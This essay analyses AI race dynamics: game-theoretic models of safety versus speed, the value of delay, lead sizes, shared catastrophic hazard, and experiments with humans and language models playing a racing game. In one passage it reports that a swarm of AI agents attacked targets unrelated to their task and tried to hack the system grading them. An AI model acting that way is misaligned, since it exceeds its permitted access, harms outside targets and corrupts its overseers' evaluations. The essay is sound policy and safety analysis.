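Private rewards for winning also matter. Grace's example has none, because the player cares only about how good the future is. If being first also brought the player profit and fame worth 10 points, it should put about 39% of its effort into safety, and if they were worth 16 points or more, it should put none into safety. But 16 points is a sixth of the difference between the best possible future and doom, so an executive who values business success that highly must care rather little about staying alive.

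The 50% carry-over is the most doubtful number. Grace reports a friend's objection that the other side might not use your safety research. A rival that spends nothing on safety will probably ignore methods that slow it down, even if they are published. It has more reason to copy methods that also improve its product, for example by making a model follow instructions more reliably. A developer that wants to protect itself from its rivals' accidents should therefore work on safety methods that are easy to adopt, and publish them.

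### What extra time is worth

So far, we have assumed that slowing down improves safety at a fixed rate. Many people doubt that it helps much. One objection Grace collected in 2022 is that safety work is best done just before dangerous AI arrives, when researchers have something similar to study. On this view, the best plan might be to get as close as possible to dangerous AI and then stop. A gloomier view is that slowing down is futile because everyone would die a few years later anyway.

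Amodei used to think there was little to gain from more time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that proposals for a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world and had no significant ability to deceive people or attack computers. Studying them to learn about dangerous AI was like trying to understand human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

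He now thinks that current models are an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go wrong. In one incident he describes, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He believes an extra year or two of work on problems like this could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

Amodei has changed his mind about slowing down without rejecting the old objection that safety work is most useful when nearly dangerous systems exist. If that is right, safety work became much more useful once those systems arrived, so the objection that was a good reason not to pause in 2023 now supports slowing down. Next year's models will be even more informative, but waiting for them uses up time in which developers could learn from today's.

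How much an extra year reduces risk depends on how fast researchers learn. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that each year of work removes the same fraction of the remaining risk of building an unsafe system, so earlier years help more than later ones. If that fraction is half, a 20% risk falls to 10% after one year and 5% after two. If it is a tenth, the risk is still about 16% after two years.

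Amodei seems to think that learning was very slow in 2023 and is fast now. Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, is much less optimistic in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. He doubts that anyone is a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe, even with AI systems helping with the research.

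Suppose a developer loses 1 unit of value for each month it delays and would lose 100 in a disaster, and its own system is the only source of danger. Another month of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of disaster by more than 1 percentage point. If the risk starts at 20% and each year of work halves it, the first month removes 1.1 points, and the developer should wait about two months. If it would lose 1,000 in a disaster, it should wait about three and a half years. If a year of work removes only a tenth of the risk, the first month removes less than 0.2 points, so a developer that would lose 100 in a disaster should not wait at all.

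A developer can also postpone a step in development without gaining much time. Lifland estimates that postponing the main training of a new model by six weeks, while research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The delay is short because researchers can use the six weeks to improve their methods. Keeping each new model out of AI research for its first 14 days would gain more time, as long as the rule stayed in force while AI took over the research. He expects that to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay it by about two months.

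These are median forecasts from a very uncertain model. They suggest that a developer should slow the activity that speeds up its progress most, and that the announced length of a pause may be a poor guide to how much it delays progress. The safety gained also depends on how the developer uses the delay. Two months are worth more if half the company joins the safety team than if the team carries on as before.

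Some critics think a delay could be harmful because computing power would accumulate. If the computing power available for training quadruples every year, a year without larger models could end with a sudden fourfold jump, giving researchers less chance to spot problems along the way. This argument is stronger against a worldwide halt than against one developer slowing down, because that developer's rivals would keep using their chips and progress worldwide would still come in fairly small steps. A speed limit also leaves fewer chips idle than a halt does, and a developer can use its spare chips to test the models it already has.

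The claim that a delay is worthless because it can't last forever is even weaker. Grace suspects that people often treat any temporary delay as no delay. Two extra years of life are worth something to most people even if the danger stays the same, and researchers may be able to reduce the danger if they use the time well.

### Whether safety can win customers

A developer would not need to weigh safety against speed so carefully if caution brought in business. Anthropic has long argued that it can start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to be responsible. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains that this means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market forces to spread them, rather than building safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

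Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. Many of the people Anthropic has hired joined because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and in the media.

This mechanism is believable because developers compete hard for a small number of skilled people. But the evidence comes from the head of the company that benefits from the story, and he gives no figures. Mowshowitz also suggests that candidates may mention a practice because they think it will help them fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much the practice matters to recruits.

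Anthropic's commercial success makes it hard to argue that a reputation for safety ruins a developer. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes the company as currently winning the AI race, with two profitable quarters in a row. This doesn't show that the reputation caused the success, since customers may simply like its models. Karpf himself thinks that a few lightly regulated companies racing for customers and investors will produce the worst possible outcomes.

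Amodei also writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to stay true to its mission. If so, the company's caution at least sometimes hurt it commercially, which counts against the idea that safety pays for itself. Gains in recruiting and reputation could later have made up for those losses, but nobody has measured that.

Customers are also likely to reward some kinds of safety more than others. A bank has good reason to pay extra for a model that doesn't leak its data or delete its files, because the bank would suffer the harm. It has much less reason to pay for a slightly lower chance of human extinction, since it would get the same protection if other customers paid. The race to the top should therefore work best for the private harms that developers already have reasons to prevent, and worst for shared disasters. Recruits may be more willing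 than customers to reward work on shared disasters, because many of them choose an employer partly on moral grounds.

The most direct example of one developer copying another came in September 2026. Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI later that day, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. But the promise was easy to match, and Mowshowitz reports that neither company has fully kept it, partly because both have trade secrets to protect.

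Trying to lead the race to the top can also speed up the race to build more capable AI. Amodei accepts that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead accelerates the whole field. Mowshowitz replies that a company can set a good example without pushing the frontier forward, because it can do so from second place, as Amodei also admits. Anthropic would have less influence from there, but it would also put less pressure on its rivals to hurry. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether other developers react more strongly to its safety practices or to its capabilities, and there is little evidence on either.

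## How being ahead or behind changes the best choice

A developer that is three months ahead of its nearest rival can spend two of those months on extra testing and still finish first. If only the rival did the extra testing, it would fall from three months behind to five. Because the same delay affects them differently, the best choice for one developer may be a mistake for the other.

A leader can also use its lead to bargain, for example by offering rivals a share of its gains if they accept limits on what they build. Such an offer is worth more if everyone expects the leader to win. Or the leader can use its best models to help build their successors and try to turn a small lead into a large one. These uses compete, because each month of testing shortens the lead by a month. A developer may plan to widen its lead now and use it for safety work later, but when the time comes it will probably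 be tempted to keep widening it.

### A race between a leader and a laggard

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* models two states, one of which is ahead. Each either races towards superintelligence or pauses to make its system as safe as possible. A state that pauses can still reach superintelligence first, so pausing in this model is closer to careful development than to giving up. The winner's system is safe if it paused, but if it raced, there is a 15% chance of a disaster that ruins both states. The researchers chose that figure after looking at surveys of AI experts.

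The outcome depends on four quantities. The capability gap, Δ, is how far ahead the leader is. The winner's advantage, *W*, runs from 0 to 1, and a state gets 1 for winning safely and 1 − *W* if its rival wins safely. The cost of losing control, *C*, is what each state loses in a disaster, so if *C* is 2, a disaster is twice as bad as winning is good. Greater uncertainty, *σ*, improves the weaker state's chances.

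If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−Δ/*σ*)). A state that races while the other pauses does as well as if it had an extra 0.15 of capability. With *σ* = 0.1, that gives these chances:

| Gap | Leader wins if both pause | Leader wins if it races alone | Laggard wins if both pause | Laggard wins if it races alone | Disaster if only the laggard races |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
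| 0 | 50% | 82% | 50% | 82% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 92% | 27% | 62% | 9% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 97% | 12% | 38% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.7% | 3% | 0.4% |

When the two states are level, either one raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82% if it races and the other doesn't. With a gap of 0.2, the leader gains only 9 percentage points by racing, because it would probably have won anyway. The laggard gains 26 points, which triples its chance, so it has much more reason to cut corners.

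A laggard that is very far behind gains only about 2 points, but in this model it is even more willing to race, because its own recklessness can hurt it only if it wins. Its haste is less dangerous to everyone when the leader is far ahead.

If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1), the states end up as follows:

| Cost of a disaster (*C*) | No gap | Gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both race | Both race |
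| 2 or 3 | Trust game | Only the laggard races |
| 4 to 8 | Trust game | Both pause |
| 9 or more | Both pause | Both pause |

Two equal states both race when *C* is below 1.59, and both pause when it is above 8.86. With a gap of 0.2 between them, both race when *C* is below 1.35, only the state that is behind races when it is between 1.35 and 3.56, and both pause when it is above 3.56.

A gap of more than about 0.13 rules out the trust game, because the leader no longer needs to match its rival. If a disaster would be bad enough, the laggard pauses because it can count on the leader to pause too. If it would be only moderately bad, the laggard takes advantage of the leader's caution.

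When *C* = 2 and the gap is 0.2, the leader does better by pausing even if the laggard races, with an average payoff of 0.51 instead of the 0.45 it gets if it races too. Pausing lowers its chance of winning from 88% to 62%, but it also lowers the chance of a disaster from 15% to 6%. At parity, a developer that paused while its rival raced would lower the chance of a disaster only from 15% to 12%, and its chance of winning would fall from 50% to 18%. A leader that pauses alone therefore gains much more safety, relative to the chance of winning it gives up, than a developer at parity would.

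With the same payoffs, a lead can be useful in bargaining. If both states paused, the leader would get 0.88 instead of 0.51, while the laggard would get 0.12 instead of 0.21. Because the leader would gain 0.37 and the laggard would lose only 0.09, the leader could offer the laggard part of the prize in return for pausing, and both would be better off. The laggard would have to believe that the leader would hand over that share after winning.

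### What carries over to companies

The most useful lesson for companies is to compare their lead with how far caution would set them back. Pausing sets the leader back by 0.15 in capability, so against a racing laggard it is still the favourite if the gap is 0.2, but the laggard becomes the favourite if the gap is 0.1. Similarly, a developer with a four-month lead can delay by three months and still expect to be ahead, but one with a two-month lead may come second if it delays that long.

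The assumption that the winner takes everything fits companies badly. If the loser still gets 0.7 of what the winner gets, two states with a gap of 0.2 both pause whenever *C* is above 0.37, so caution can be worthwhile for both even if a disaster would be far less bad than extinction. But the model omits customers who leave during a delay and investors who lose patience, so real companies would be less cautious than this suggests.

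The race in the model also ends when somebody wins. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* acknowledges that a loser might go on to build its own system, and a losing company almost certainly would. A leader that finished safely could still be destroyed by a careless rival's accident a few months later, unless the leader used those months to make such an accident less likely.

The researchers describe *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but someone always wins in their formulas, so *σ* measures how much luck affects who wins. If *σ* doubles to 0.2, a state that races alone at parity raises its chance of winning to only 68%, and both states pause once *C* is above 2.16. Cutting corners is less attractive when the extra speed is less likely to decide the race. This probably applies to AI companies too, since a clever idea can matter more than a few weeks' head start.

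### What people do when they fall behind

In practice, a developer that is behind may not work out its best response. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, from July 2026, analysed the choices of 338 people who played an online race game for money. The researchers put them in pairs and asked each player to run a company developing a technology. In each round, both players chose safe or unsafe development at the same time. A safe move took a player forward one step, and an unsafe move one and a half.

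In each round, players also earned 1 unit each if both played safe and 2 each if both played unsafe. If their choices differed, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth onwards each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player with the most steps won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared it.

Only winners, including tied ones, risked losing their earnings. A winner that had made only unsafe moves had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything it had earned, depending on its group. A winner that had made half its moves unsafely had half that chance.

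In a race of nine rounds, the average length, two players who are always safe get 59 units each. Two who are always unsafe get an average of 61 each when the maximum risk is 10%, 27 when it is 60%, and 7 when it is 90%. In the two riskier groups, then, both players end up worse off than if they had always been safe. But in every group, a player can gain by making one unsafe move against a rival that makes none. Even in the riskiest group, that player has a 90% chance of keeping the whole prize, for an average payoff of about 99.

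After the first round, players chose the unsafe option 64% of the time in the 10% risk group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. The researchers had planned to compare the 60% and 90% groups and found no difference, although two players who always raced would have earned only a quarter as much in the 90% group. They added the 10% group later. They had also expected players who liked risky gambles to race more, but those players did not.

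Neither prediction was confirmed, so the researchers looked for other patterns. The clearest was imitation. A player's odds of making an unsafe move were roughly twice as high if its rival had just made one. The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just moved safely, a player's odds of making an unsafe move were about a quarter lower for each step it was ahead. This result is barely statistically significant, and it is no longer significant when the analysis leaves out how the player began. When a player had just made an unsafe move, the estimate is in the opposite direction, with higher odds of another unsafe move the further ahead the player was.

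The researchers had not committed to these analyses in advance, so some of the patterns may be flukes. The game also had no shared disaster, because the loser kept its earnings whatever happened to the winner. The experiment is useful mainly as a reminder that people may race because their rival does, even when both would earn more by being careful.

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues repeated the game with language models as players. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, and Claude Opus 5 33%. Google's Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54%, came close to the human rate of 56%.

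The rival's last move best predicted what people and Claude Sonnet 5 would do, but it predicted almost nothing about GPT-5-nano's choices, which depended more on its position in the race. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe moves 20% of the time when it was in front and 33% when it was last. GPT-5.4-nano made them about 85% of the time wherever it was.

The pattern for GPT-5-nano reversed when the prompt described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, and the model raced 63% of the time when it was in front and 50% when it was in last place. Pham and colleagues suggest this is because unsafe moves put a player in front, so the leaders are often players that were already reckless. The human results on position are hard to interpret for the same reason.

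These results are better evidence of how prompts affect models than of how a company would behave. Unsafe play was 50 to 98 percentage points higher when the imaginary executive was as fond of risk as possible than when the executive was as cautious as possible, whereas people's real attitudes to risk made no difference. It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. A small open model, tested separately, answered 97% of questions about the rules correctly but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time.

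### How large the leads are now

Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one index of capability. The best score rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024. In November 2026, Epoch gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 174, five points above the previous record, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, five points is a lead of about four months.

Anthropic's apparent four-month lead lasted eight days. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), and Epoch found that it roughly tied with Anthropic's model. OpenAI can't have done four months of work in eight days, so it must have had most of the new model ready when Anthropic released its own. The gap between released models can therefore be a poor guide to the gap between developers, and a company that slows down because it seems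 to be four months ahead may barely be ahead. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* suggests that uncertainty about who is ahead would make a pause more stable, but its model does not test this.

Progress has also sped up. The best score rose from 162.5 in June to 174 in November, about twice as fast as the earlier trend. At that pace, a five-point lead equals only about two months of progress.

A single score also hides that a developer can be ahead in the work its customers pay for and behind in the work that speeds up research. When Epoch graded the models by hand on work like that of its own staff, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. But OpenAI reports that its model beats Fable by 5.5 points on a test of professional work, at about a twentieth of the cost. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored higher than Fable on business workflows but lower on coding, according to Hindustan Times'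 *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*.

Other developers have been further behind, but not permanently. In July 2026, the best models from Google, xAI and Meta were each about eight points below the record on Epoch's index, or roughly seven months behind at the earlier pace. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, was about five points below. Google's best score came from a model released in February, so its actual gap was probably smaller. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that by November Google held first place on a different index, until Fable 5.2 overtook it.

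Leads used to last longer. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed at the top of Epoch's index for almost a year from March 2023, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls a record. But OpenAI still had the top score on all but 39 days from September 2024 to June 2026. Google took first place twice, for 16 days and then for 23. OpenAI's lead was often small, but the company kept regaining it.

The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gives some idea of how quickly a capability spreads. According to Epoch AI, open-weight models were an average of three months behind in 2025 and have been an average of four months behind since January 2026. The conversion into months is rough. Epoch gives the average gap in 2026 as eight points, which would be nearly seven months if models improve by 14 points a year.

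The lag seems to be longer in computer hacking and defence. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported in August that a British government institute put the lag at four to seven months and found it was shrinking. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months. If a developer delays a dangerous capability by a year, others could therefore give it away before the year is over.

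Anthropic and OpenAI currently look more like the model's equal states than like a leader and a laggard. If the winner takes everything, they are in a trust game over a wide range of possible disasters. If the loser still gets 0.7 of the winner's payoff, they are in a trust game for any *C* up to about 2, and above that each should pause whatever the other does. Google and xAI may have more to gain from cutting corners when they are behind, but Google's return to the top suggests that a developer can also catch up by waiting until its next model is ready.

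### Whether leads grow or shrink

The strongest reason to think leads will grow is that AI now speeds up AI research. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined internal data from Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Later that month, METR reported that the length of tasks AI can complete, mostly software tasks, was doubling about every 3.6 months.

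This is good evidence of acceleration, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's lead is growing, because OpenAI's models may be speeding up its research just as much. The quick arrival of GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that OpenAI was not falling far behind.

If a follower goes through the same stages as the leader three months later, and gets the same help from its own AI at each stage, it stays three months behind however fast both of them go. But the gap in capability depends on their speed. The follower is 3.5 points behind if both gain 14 capability points a year, and 7 points behind if both gain 28. Acceleration can therefore widen the leader's lead in capability without lengthening its lead in time. The wider gap may matter a great deal to an army, but a leading developer still has the same three months to spend on testing.

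A lead measured in months grows only if the leader has something that the follower will lack when it reaches the same stage, such as more computing power or better researchers. A model that the leader keeps to itself could also help. If Anthropic sells its best model, OpenAI's engineers can in principle use it to speed up their own work. A developer that wants to widen its lead therefore has a reason to keep its best models from customers, even though doing so gives up revenue and makes its real position harder for rivals to see.

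Imitation helps followers catch up. Besides copying or stealing the leader's models, they can avoid its failed experiments, since knowing that something works saves a lot of time even without the details. Anthropic evidently worries about this. It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers.

So far, imitation seems to have kept public leads short. The open-weight lag grew by about a month while progress sped up. This might be a first sign that leads are growing, but the change is small and the measure is imprecise. If AI research began to move one developer further ahead of the rest, the effect would probably appear first in models that nobody outside the company can test.

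### Spending a lead or saving it

Whether a leader should spend its lead on safety depends on how easily it can regain that lead. Suppose that each year imitation removes half of a lead and the leader's advantages add two months. A four-month lead then stays the same. If the leader spends two of those months on testing, its lead recovers to three months after one year and three and a half after two, only half a month less than if it had skipped the testing.

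Suppose instead that leads double every year. A lead of four months would grow to 16 months in two years, but if the leader used two months for the same testing at the start, its lead would grow to only eight. A selfish leader therefore has a reason to save its lead for later, when it would provide far more time.

Saving the lead for later is risky, however, because a lead is most likely to grow that fast when AI is improving AI. A leader that waits for an enormous lead before being careful may have to take the most dangerous step, handing its research over to AI, first. If it would lose much more from a disaster than from a shorter lead, it should use at least some of its lead to be careful before that step.

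A developer that is behind faces the opposite pressures. If leads shrink by themselves, it has little reason to cut corners, because it can copy what works and learn from the leader's accidents. It may arrive a few months late, but that is tolerable in a market where the runner-up does well. If leads grow by themselves, its chances get worse every month, so the best time to gamble is now. Two careless developers would also be most dangerous when leads grow this way.

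The leader should also worry about a desperate laggard. It can make the laggard's gamble less attractive by promising to share its gains, or by staying close enough that the laggard still has some hope of catching up. Fudenberg and Koh even describe a strategy in which the leader waits. But a leader that expects its lead to grow may prefer to postpone any deal, since the laggard will have less to bargain with later. For the same reason, the laggard should want to negotiate now, while its ability to race still gives it leverage.

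## Risk that falls on rivals, and the number of developers

A leader that uses part of its lead for testing also protects its rivals. A developer that hurries endangers its rivals as much as itself but keeps the whole gain from arriving sooner. Economists call harm that falls on other people an externality, and the harm from hurrying is the hazard externality. The hazard is the chance per month of a shared disaster, given that it has not happened yet.

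Suppose three developers would each lose 100 in a disaster, and each can take a shortcut that is worth 2 to it but raises the risk of disaster by 1 percentage point. A developer that takes the shortcut gains 2 and loses 1 on average from the added risk, for a net gain of 1. But if all three take it, the risk rises by 3 points, and each developer gains 2 and loses 3 on average.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much this could matter. In the model, labs compete for a commercial prize while sharing the risk of a catastrophe.

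### How the model works

Gan follows three labs through a takeoff, which starts when AI can do the engineering work of AI research and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed research share, the fraction of its computing power used to build more capable models. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

A lab's research share determines when it reaches the end of the takeoff. A lab with a 50% share takes 18 months, and one with a 25% share takes only about four months longer. The delay is small partly because computing power doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more of it at each stage. Research computing also has diminishing returns, since a lab needs four times as much of it to go twice as fast.

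The hazard comes both from using a model of a given capability, which is dangerous for as long as the model is in use, and from training a more capable one, which adds danger with each increase in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both dangers, and a year of safety research at the normal rate cuts the hazard of every later model by almost two thirds.

The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the hazard over the whole takeoff, and the probability of a catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). For example, a hazard of 1% a month for a year gives an *H* of 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. At full speed, *H* is 1.39 and the probability is 75%. Three quarters of that hazard comes in roughly the last three months.

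Gan then defines the value of a month as the amount by which one more month of delay lowers *H*. When the labs put half their computing into research, the value is 8.3%, so a month's delay by all three would lower *H* by about 0.083 and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

A catastrophe at any lab destroys all three labs. If there is no catastrophe, each lab keeps a business of equal value, and one lab also wins a prize worth three times as much as one business. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year multiplies them by 2.5.

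### What a lab demands for one more month

A lab should accept another month of delay only if the month removes enough danger, and Gan calls the required amount the lab's hurdle. Under a common rule, all three labs slow down together, so no lab's chance of winning the prize changes. Each lab loses only by waiting a month longer for the same payoff. Gan sets this loss, the discount rate *r*, at 0.25% a month, so the hurdle is also 0.25%.

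A lab that delays alone also waits a month longer, but its chance of winning the prize falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%, which takes another 2.5% off its expected payoff. The delay therefore lowers its expected payoff by 2.75% in total. In return, *H* falls by only a third of the value of a month, because the lab's own system creates only a third of the danger. The lab should wait only if that third is more than 2.75%, so its hurdle is about 8.3%.

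In general, a racing lab's hurdle is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of labs, *κ* measures how much a head start improves the odds, and *π* is the prize's share of the industry's total value (half in this case). The first term is larger than *r* because of the hazard externality, and the second comes from the contest for the prize. If a lottery decided who won the prize, *κ* would be zero and the hurdle would be 0.75%.

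As the labs slow down, the value of a month falls, and they stop slowing when it reaches their hurdle.

| | Hurdle per month | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, prize by lottery | 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Computing power would grow almost 3,000-fold in 69 months, so even with a research share of 0.06%, a lab under the common rule would end up using about three times as much computing for research as a racing lab used at the start. Gan also tests a rule that is allowed to delay arrival by at most a year, which is easier to imagine companies accepting. Under that rule, the takeoff lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47%.

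In this model, racing is rational for each lab but leaves them all worse off. According to Gan's payoff formula, each lab's expected payoff is more than three times as high under the common rule as in the race, even after discounting for the longer wait. But as in a prisoner's dilemma, each lab would gain by speeding up again if it were sure the others would keep to the rule.

Labs in Gan's model still gain by cheating at such a high risk, although a 50% risk was enough to turn Grace's arms race into a trust game. A player in Grace's game either builds or passes, so a lone builder brings on the whole risk at once, whereas a lab in Gan's model can go slightly faster and add slightly to the risk. At the slow common pace, a month saved adds less than 0.1% to the hazard and is worth 2.75% to the lab that saves it, so a lab can nearly always gain from some amount of cheating.

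*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* finds that making a catastrophe worse deters nobody, because the loss appears in every player's payoff and cancels out when each decides when to deploy. In Gan's model, the danger doesn't cancel, because a lab that slows down lowers the total. *Strategic Preemption* also cites a finding by Growiec and Prettner (2025) that people become more impatient as existential risk rises. In Gan's formula, greater impatience raises *r*, which raises each racing lab's hurdle by *N* times as much.

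### When a slower pace adds danger

Going slower gives researchers more time to learn before each new capability arrives, but it also means more months with dangerous models in use. At the racing pace, an extra month of learning removes 10.8% of hazard and an extra month of exposure adds 2.6%, so a month's delay reduces hazard by about 8.3% on net. If researchers learned nothing from the extra time, slowing down would only add exposure and make everyone less safe, so even the best common rule would be for labs to go as fast as they could.

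Better safety methods also make labs want to go faster. In Gan's model, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept to the same pace. But each month of delay now removes slightly less danger, so they raise their research share from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. With larger improvements, faster research also cancels between a quarter and a third of the gain. The labs still end up safer than before, so this is an argument for limiting speed as well as improving safety.

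Requiring more safety work has limits for the same reason. If every lab must put 25% of its computing into safety instead of 5%, the labs use all the rest for research, and the risk falls to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower the risk to 4%. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety audits but not speed, to leave the incentive to race in place.

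### How much depends on the chosen numbers

The figures for three racing labs are assumptions. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% risk and the number of companies from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offered them "for the sake of example." Gan also assumed that racing labs put half their computing into research, then looked for the value of *κ* that would make this their best choice. The model therefore shows how strong the competition would have to be for such a fast and dangerous race to make sense to the labs, but it can't show that real labs have an incentive to race.

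The competition doesn't have to be very strong. With the fitted *κ*, a lab that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals has only a 55% chance of winning the prize, and many people would expect a year's lead at that stage to be worth more. But the results depend heavily on how much a head start matters, which nobody has measured. If it matters half as much, the labs use only 8% of their computing for research and the risk is 49%. If it matters twice as much, they go as fast as they can and the risk is 81%.

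The gains from cooperation are much smaller if AI is less dangerous. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed. The hurdle that matches the assumed pace is only 1.7% a month, and a year's head start needs to improve a lab's odds by only about 12% to produce it. A common rule lowers the risk to 4% and raises each lab's expected payoff by about a fifth, instead of more than tripling it. Companies might decide that this gain doesn't justify the effort of negotiating and policing a rule.

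Gan also asks how much of the extra risk comes from the contest for the prize. Removing the contest first lowers the risk from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. If the labs first count all the danger they create, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the contest afterwards accounts for only 39% of the improvement. The order matters because the effects of the contest and of undercounting the danger multiply. A lab that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every reason for haste, including the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the improvement, but only 44% when the full-speed risk is 25%, so the prize is the main cause only if the danger is high.

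The fit fails for takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, because no value of *κ* makes a 50% research share the best choice. A shorter takeoff concentrates the same total danger in fewer months, so each extra month of exposure does more harm. With a nine-month takeoff, a lab whose rivals chose 50% would do better either by almost stopping or by going as fast as possible. If Gan instead keeps *κ* at its original value, labs facing a takeoff of nine or twelve months still race at the maximum speed.

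The fit also fails when the full-speed risk is below about 12%, because the labs then have reason to go faster than Gan assumed even without a contest. At a risk of 10%, the value of a month at the assumed pace is 0.63%, which is below the lottery hurdle of 0.75%. Surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5% to 10%. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, which would probably be more dangerous. Still, an executive who put the risk of a full-speed takeoff that low would have a selfish reason to hurry, even if being early didn't help win the prize.

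### Two labs or five

In Gan's main version of the model, the pressure to race grows with the number of labs, because each lab is responsible for a smaller part of the danger and has more rivals to take the prize from.

| Labs | Hurdle per month | Research share | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
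| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

Five labs give the same result as four, because the labs cannot go any faster. No real company could work like this for long, since 95% for research and 5% for safety leaves nothing for customers, whose payments help to buy the chips. The model leaves out those payments, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. By the same formula, a lab with no rivals would have a hurdle of 0.25% and would choose the same pace as it would under a common rule.

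This version also divides a fixed amount of danger among the labs, however many there are. A more natural assumption is that each new lab adds its own danger. In that case the hurdle is highest with three labs and falls slightly with more, because each lab keeps its own business whoever wins, and the prize becomes a smaller part of the industry's value. The labs may slow down a little as others join, but the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, from one lab to five.

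Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's older model usually produces the same result, and so does the one by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which firms divide a fixed pool of resources. A fixed pool fits the breakup of an existing company, while Gan's setup fits a newcomer that buys its own chips. In the Bueno de Mesquita model, firms in a market above a critical size keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda, one of the researchers, told UChicago Harris (2026), the University of Chicago's public policy school, that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether it was in the market or not, "so they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

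Dziuda's explanation is the selfish version of the argument that "they will build it anyway". In a large market, many firms can each say they would add little to the danger.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that adding a cautious public developer can make the race safer in some conditions, even though it increases the number of competitors. They also find that giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on the danger reverses at the critical market size. When there are few firms, extra resources can reduce the danger because each firm can do more safety work as well as move faster. Restricting computing power could therefore increase the danger in a concentrated industry.

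### What one lab can achieve alone

If one of Gan's three labs alone commits to the common rule's pace, the other two slow down, but only from a research share of 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction they would get if all three adopted that pace.

Under Gan's payoff formula, the restrained lab's expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's more than doubles. The rivals gain because they are safer and have one fewer serious competitor.

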